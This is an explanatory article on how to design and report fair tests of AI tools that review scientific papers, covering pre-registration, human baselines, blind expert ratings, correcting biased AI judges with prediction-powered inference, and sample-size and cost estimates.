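| "As good as a human referee" | A review of every paper by a qualified referee, scored by the same experts under the same rule, and a margin set beforehand for how much worse still counts as equal |
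| "Useful alongside human referees" | Referees randomly assigned to work with or without the tool, and blind ratings of the reviews they write |

The second claim needs a margin because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two reviewers are equal. A test on ten papers will rarely find a difference between two competent reviewers. The organiser might decide in advance that a tool is as good as a referee if its true win rate against the referee is at least 40%. The tool then passes only if the whole confidence interval for that rate is above 40%.

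The third claim needs a trial that compares human reviewing with and without the tool. Livaudais and Iourovitski report one from 2024 in *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*. It had 60 reviewers, 73 people who rated the reviews, and 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning. On a scale from 0 to 5, reviews averaged 3.3 when people worked alone and 4.2 when they worked with Symby, an AI tool from the researchers' own company.

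Some of that gain may come from reviewers expecting AI help. The researchers told half of the reviewers that AI might augment their reviews, whether or not it did, and those reviewers scored an average of 3.6, compared with 3.2 for the others. A stricter trial would also give the referees without the tool something to work with, such as a plain checklist. The language models in this trial are now obsolete, but Kim and colleagues, who ran the 45-scientist study, cite a large randomised study at the 2025 ICLR conference in which AI feedback made human reviews more informative.

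### Before anyone writes a review

The organiser first registers the claim, the scoring rule and the analysis on a public site that records the date. The plan specifies the number of papers, how ties and crashes count, and which result will determine whether the claim is supported. It also commits the organiser to publish the results whatever they are. This removes most opportunities to choose a favourable result afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, also includes a plan reported before the test and checks that outsiders can verify.

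The plan must also define a good review. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language model benchmarks and found that 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. It recommends defining precisely what is being measured and measuring each component separately. For a paper reviewer, the organiser could define quality as the number of the first 15 concerns that are both correct and important, and also report correctness and importance separately.

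An independent party, such as a journal or a scholarly society, then draws the papers at random from a stated source, so the choice doesn't favour the maker's tool. Only 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined used any random sampling, while 27% used material partly because it was easy to get.

The papers should be unpublished or have appeared after the language models' training ended. Unpublished drafts are better because a tool with web access can't look up their reviews. But their authors have to agree to let several companies process the drafts, and authors who agree may not be typical.

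Next, the organiser fixes each system's version, language model, prompt and budget, and asks the rivals' makers to approve the settings for their own products. A maker may object even to a rule that applies to every system. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, ran all six language models in their comparison without reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. A maker whose scaffold relies on that mode might reasonably have asked for it. All the systems should review the papers within a few days of each other, because a company can change a closed product without announcing it.

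### Commissioning the human reviews

For the second claim, the organiser randomly picks a referee for each paper from a pool of qualified people and gives the referee the same instructions and limit on concerns as the AI systems. The organiser also reports how long the referees had and how much they were paid, since both affect the baseline.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists details that suit this purpose. A report that follows it gives the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and AI tests. If there is no human baseline, the report gives the reason and another reference point.

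Developers do not always report such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports with the standard and found that many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

The organiser must also decide whether referees may use AI. If the baseline is meant to be unaided human judgement, referees have to agree not to use it, and the organiser can't count on spotting those who break the agreement. The raters in Livaudais and Iourovitski's trial identified AI-generated reviews with 39% accuracy, which was not distinguishable from chance.

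### One format and blind ratings

Before the experts see anything, an editor splits every review into separate concerns and puts each concern in the same format, a sentence stating the problem followed by the evidence. The editor keeps the originals so that others can check that no meaning changed.

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study knew which reviews were AI-generated. The AI reviewers' concerns had labelled parts for the main point, the criterion and the evidence, while each human concern was a plain paragraph. The survey also asked the scientists directly about the "AI-generated reviews".

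Knowing the source of a review can change how raters score it. Livaudais and Iourovitski told half of their raters that AI might have been involved, and those raters gave an average score of 3.0, compared with 3.7 from the others. A drop in all scores would not harm a comparison between people and AI, but raters who know or guess the source may mark down only the AI reviews. The organiser can test the blinding by asking each expert to guess who wrote a concern.

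The experts then rate each concern with the paper in front of them. Kim and colleagues' instructions are a useful starting point. Their scientists marked a concern as incorrect if they even slightly doubted it, and as insignificant if the review would be better without it. The scientists had no training session, which may be one reason they often disagreed about significance. The organiser could find and correct unclear definitions by running a pilot on a few extra papers.

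Finding the experts takes time. Kim and colleagues recruited theirs between September 2025 and April 2026 by emailing scientists, sending each volunteer a list of ten papers, and asking which ones the volunteer felt qualified to judge. Each expert then had at least a month to do the judging. The experts should not include anyone who wrote one of the reviews.

### Planted errors, controls and publication

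To measure recall and false alarms, the organiser also gives every reviewer a separate set of papers, some with planted errors and some without. The set is separate because planting errors in the main papers would change the win rate. The organiser also measures how often the experts' verdicts are wrong by counting how often they mark criticisms of planted errors as incorrect.

If a tool wins on the experts' ratings but finds fewer planted errors than its rival, the two tests may be measuring different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the general principle of convergent validity, which is that tests of the same ability should produce related scores. Discriminant validity is the related principle that a score should not simply follow something else. For AI reviewers, the most obvious alternative is length, so the organiser should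 check whether the longer review usually won.

The organiser publishes every review and verdict, including those for crashed runs and lost matches, so that others can recalculate the ranking under another scoring rule. Publication also lets makers tune their systems to these papers, so each new round needs a new sample of papers. The organiser can keep some of the planted errors private for reuse, as Bean and colleagues recommend for benchmarks in general.

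### Using an AI judge without trusting it

Experts are expensive, so an AI judge can rate every match while experts rate only a random subset. The organiser then uses the experts' ratings to correct the judge's figures. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that it corrects the judge's average bias directly, so the organiser doesn't need separate estimates of how often the judge errs in each direction.

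Suppose reviewers A and B review the same 300 papers, and the AI judge prefers A's review for 210 of them, or 70%. Experts compare the two reviews for 60 of the papers, drawn at random, without seeing the AI judge's verdicts.

| | Experts pick A | Experts pick B |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge picks A | 33 | 10 |
| AI judge picks B | 1 | 16 |

On these 60 papers, the judge picked A 43 times (71.7%) and the experts picked A 34 times (56.7%), so the judge overstated A's win rate by 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from the judge's 70% on all the papers gives a corrected win rate of 55%.

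| Method | A's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone, 300 papers | 70% | 65% to 75% |
| Experts alone, 60 papers | 57% | 44% to 69% |
| AI judge corrected by experts | 55% | 44% to 66% |

A would have won clearly on the judge's verdicts alone. But the corrected interval includes 50%, so the test hasn't shown that A is better. This interval is slightly narrower than the one from the experts alone, because the judge's verdicts on the other 240 papers add some information.

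How much information they contain depends on how closely the judge follows the experts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of expert verdicts that would be equally precise without a judge:

effective number = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)).

Here n is the number of matches that experts judged, N is the total, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example ρ is 0.64, so 60 expert verdicts combined with the judge's give about the same precision as 90 expert verdicts alone. The formula applies to a refined version of the method that gives a weak judge less weight. In the example, the refinement moves the estimate to 55.5% and narrows the interval slightly, to 45–66%.

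Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert verdicts per system and sets 15 as the minimum. Those numbers make the correction reliable, but as the example shows, even 60 verdicts can leave an interval more than 20 points wide. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and useless if it is below 0.2.

The matches that the experts judge must be a random sample. If they judge only the matches that look easy, the correction will miss the AI judge's errors on the hard ones. The organiser also can't use the sample to improve the AI judge. Even rewording its prompt after looking at a few disagreements makes the AI judge fit those papers better than the rest, and the correction will then be too small.

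### Why high agreement is not enough

The correction is needed even if the judge usually agrees with experts. Suppose two equally good tools play 2,000 matches, and the judge gets 5% of them wrong, always in A's favour. The judge agrees with the experts 95% of the time and has a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent. But A's observed win rate is 55%, with an interval of 53% to 57%. More matches would narrow the interval without removing A's false lead.

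Arawjo's simulations show the same problem. With numerical scores, uncorrected tests most often found differences that did not exist when agreement, by several common measures, was between 0.80 and 0.90. With yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but in one strongly biased case the tests still found false differences about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81.

A judge's bias can also hide a real difference. In an example with simulated data, Arawjo compared two versions of a tool that writes feedback for people practising job interviews. One wrote more plainly and was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the AI judge rewarded length and rated it 0.08 points worse. After a correction based on 15 hand-scored items per version, the plain version led by 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement with the hand scores was 0.83, so the tool's developer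 could not have detected the problem from that figure.

### When an AI judge saves expert time

Prediction-powered inference suits verdicts on which experts agree with each other. In *ScholarPeer*, the judge agreed with experts on which review was better with a kappa of 0.76. For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa is often close to the correlation ρ, so ρ² would be roughly 0.58, well above Arawjo's threshold.

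Verdicts on single concerns are less promising. In the 45-scientist study, two experts who judged whether the same concern was correct had a kappa of 0.28. An AI judge that matched an expert as well as a second expert does would have a ρ² of about 0.08, which would save almost no expert work. Kim and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on correctness 87.9% of the time, but two scientists would agree about 80% of the time by chance. When human raters don't agree substantially with each other, Arawjo advises using people for all the ratings.

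The simple correction also assumes that the organiser chose the matches without regard to earlier results. Some efficient tournaments instead choose each opponent based on the results so far, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to their rankings.

### How many papers

The number of papers needed depends mostly on how small a lead the organiser wants to detect. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning the test has an 80% chance of detecting the lead if it is real. The figures below assume a two-sided test at the 5% level and one match per paper, so that the matches are independent.

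| True win rate | Papers needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes roughly four times as many papers. A small test is therefore enough for a maker that expects its reviewer to win 80% of its matches, but finding the better of two closely matched reviewers takes hundreds of papers.

Showing that a tool is as good as a referee takes about as many papers as detecting a 60% win rate. Suppose the two are truly equal, and the lowest win rate that counts as equal is set at 40%. The study then needs about 191 papers for an 80% chance of showing that the tool is above that limit. With 50 papers, the limit would have to drop to about 31% to keep the same chance, so the study could show only that referees beat the tool in at most about 69% of matches, which few people would call equal.

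Small tests are even less reliable when they have many entrants. Arawjo wrote eight prompts for a small language model and scored them on random samples of 20 items from a set of 120. The prompt with the highest score was an inferior one 43% of the time.

The organiser can use fewer papers by comparing scores instead of counting wins, because a win rate discards the winning margin. If A's lead in valid concerns is normally distributed across papers, and A would win 60% of matches, a test of the average lead needs about 122 papers instead of 194. The organiser can still publish the win rate alongside the average lead.

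Most published benchmarks do not include these calculations. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined, only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 32% included a human baseline.

### What the experts' time buys

The 45-scientist study took 469 hours to cover 2,960 concerns, or about 9.5 minutes per concern. At that rate, 50 papers with three reviews of 15 concerns each would take about 356 expert hours. The three reviews could come from the maker's tool, a rival tool and a referee.

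That rate includes second ratings, by another scientist, of 908 of the concerns. A single rating took about 7.3 minutes, so rating all 2,250 concerns in the 50-paper design would take about 273 hours once and about 546 hours twice. The table uses 9.5 minutes throughout.

| Design | Papers | Expert hours | Smallest true win rate it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tools, five concerns each | 30 | 48 | 75% |
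| Two tools and a referee, 15 concerns each | 50 | 356 | About 70% |
| Two tools, 15 concerns each, AI judge on all papers and experts on 101 | 600 | 480 | 60% |
| Two tools, 15 concerns each, experts on all papers | 194 | 922 | 60% |
| Two tools and a referee, 15 concerns each | 194 | 1,382 | 60% |

Only the last design in the table could support, with a 40% margin, a claim that an AI reviewer is as good as a referee. Its hours do not include the time to write the human reviews. If a referee spends five hours on each paper, those reviews add 970 hours, compared with 250 for the 50-paper version.

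The 50-paper design could still detect a large difference in the quality of the concerns. In the 45-scientist study, GPT-5.2 led the top-rated human by 11.6 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 20.3 on 81 papers. On 50 papers the interval would extend about 11 points either side, so an 11.6-point lead would barely be distinguishable from zero. Longer reviews might narrow the interval, since the AI reviews in that study had only about four concerns each.

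The design with an AI judge assumes that the judge is as good as ScholarPeer's. It takes about 442 fewer expert hours than the all-expert test of two tools, but needs 406 more papers, each reviewed by both tools. If one tool costs $49.99 per review and the other costs $1, those extra reviews cost about $20,700, before the cost of running the judge. Using the judge would then save money only if an expert hour costs more than about $47. If both tools cost $1 per review, it would save money at almost any wage.

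An AI judge saves less time when AI reviewers are compared with human referees than when they are compared only with each other. The organiser would need a human review for every paper the judge rates, and commissioning hundreds of extra reviews would take more time than the judge saves.

### A version for a small team

A small team could compare its tool with one rival on 30 papers, using only each system's five top-ranked concerns. The experts would rate 300 concerns in about 48 hours. If the tool truly wins 75% of such matches, this test has about an 80% chance of detecting the advantage. The tool would need at least 21 wins out of 30, and with exactly 21 the interval for its win rate would be 52% to 83%.

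The team saves money by leaving out the referees, the AI judge and all but one rival. It should keep the inexpensive parts of the protocol: a registered plan, a random draw by an outsider, settings that the rival has approved, blind ratings and full publication. The team can also afford a set of planted errors, because once an expert has confirmed the errors, checking whether a review mentions them is quick. With 50 planted errors, a recall of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%.

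A successful result would support a claim such as "On 30 recent working papers in labour economics, experts found more points that were both correct and important in the first five comments from version 2.1 of our tool than in the first five from version 1.4 of the rival tool." It would not support a claim about other fields, longer reviews, other rivals or human referees.

### Questions to ask about a published win rate

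- Does the claim concern rival tools, human referees or referees who use the tool, and did the test include that comparison?
- Who chose the papers, and could any system have seen them or their reviews before?
- How many different papers were there, and how wide is the confidence interval?
- What did a reviewer lose for a false criticism?
- Who or what judged the reviews, and did the judge have the papers?
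- If the judge was an AI, how often did experts disagree with it, and which system did those disagreements favour?
- Which version, language model and settings did each rival use, and did its maker approve them?
- Did the organiser register the plan beforehand and publish every review and verdict?
- How many more correct and important problems did the winner find per paper?
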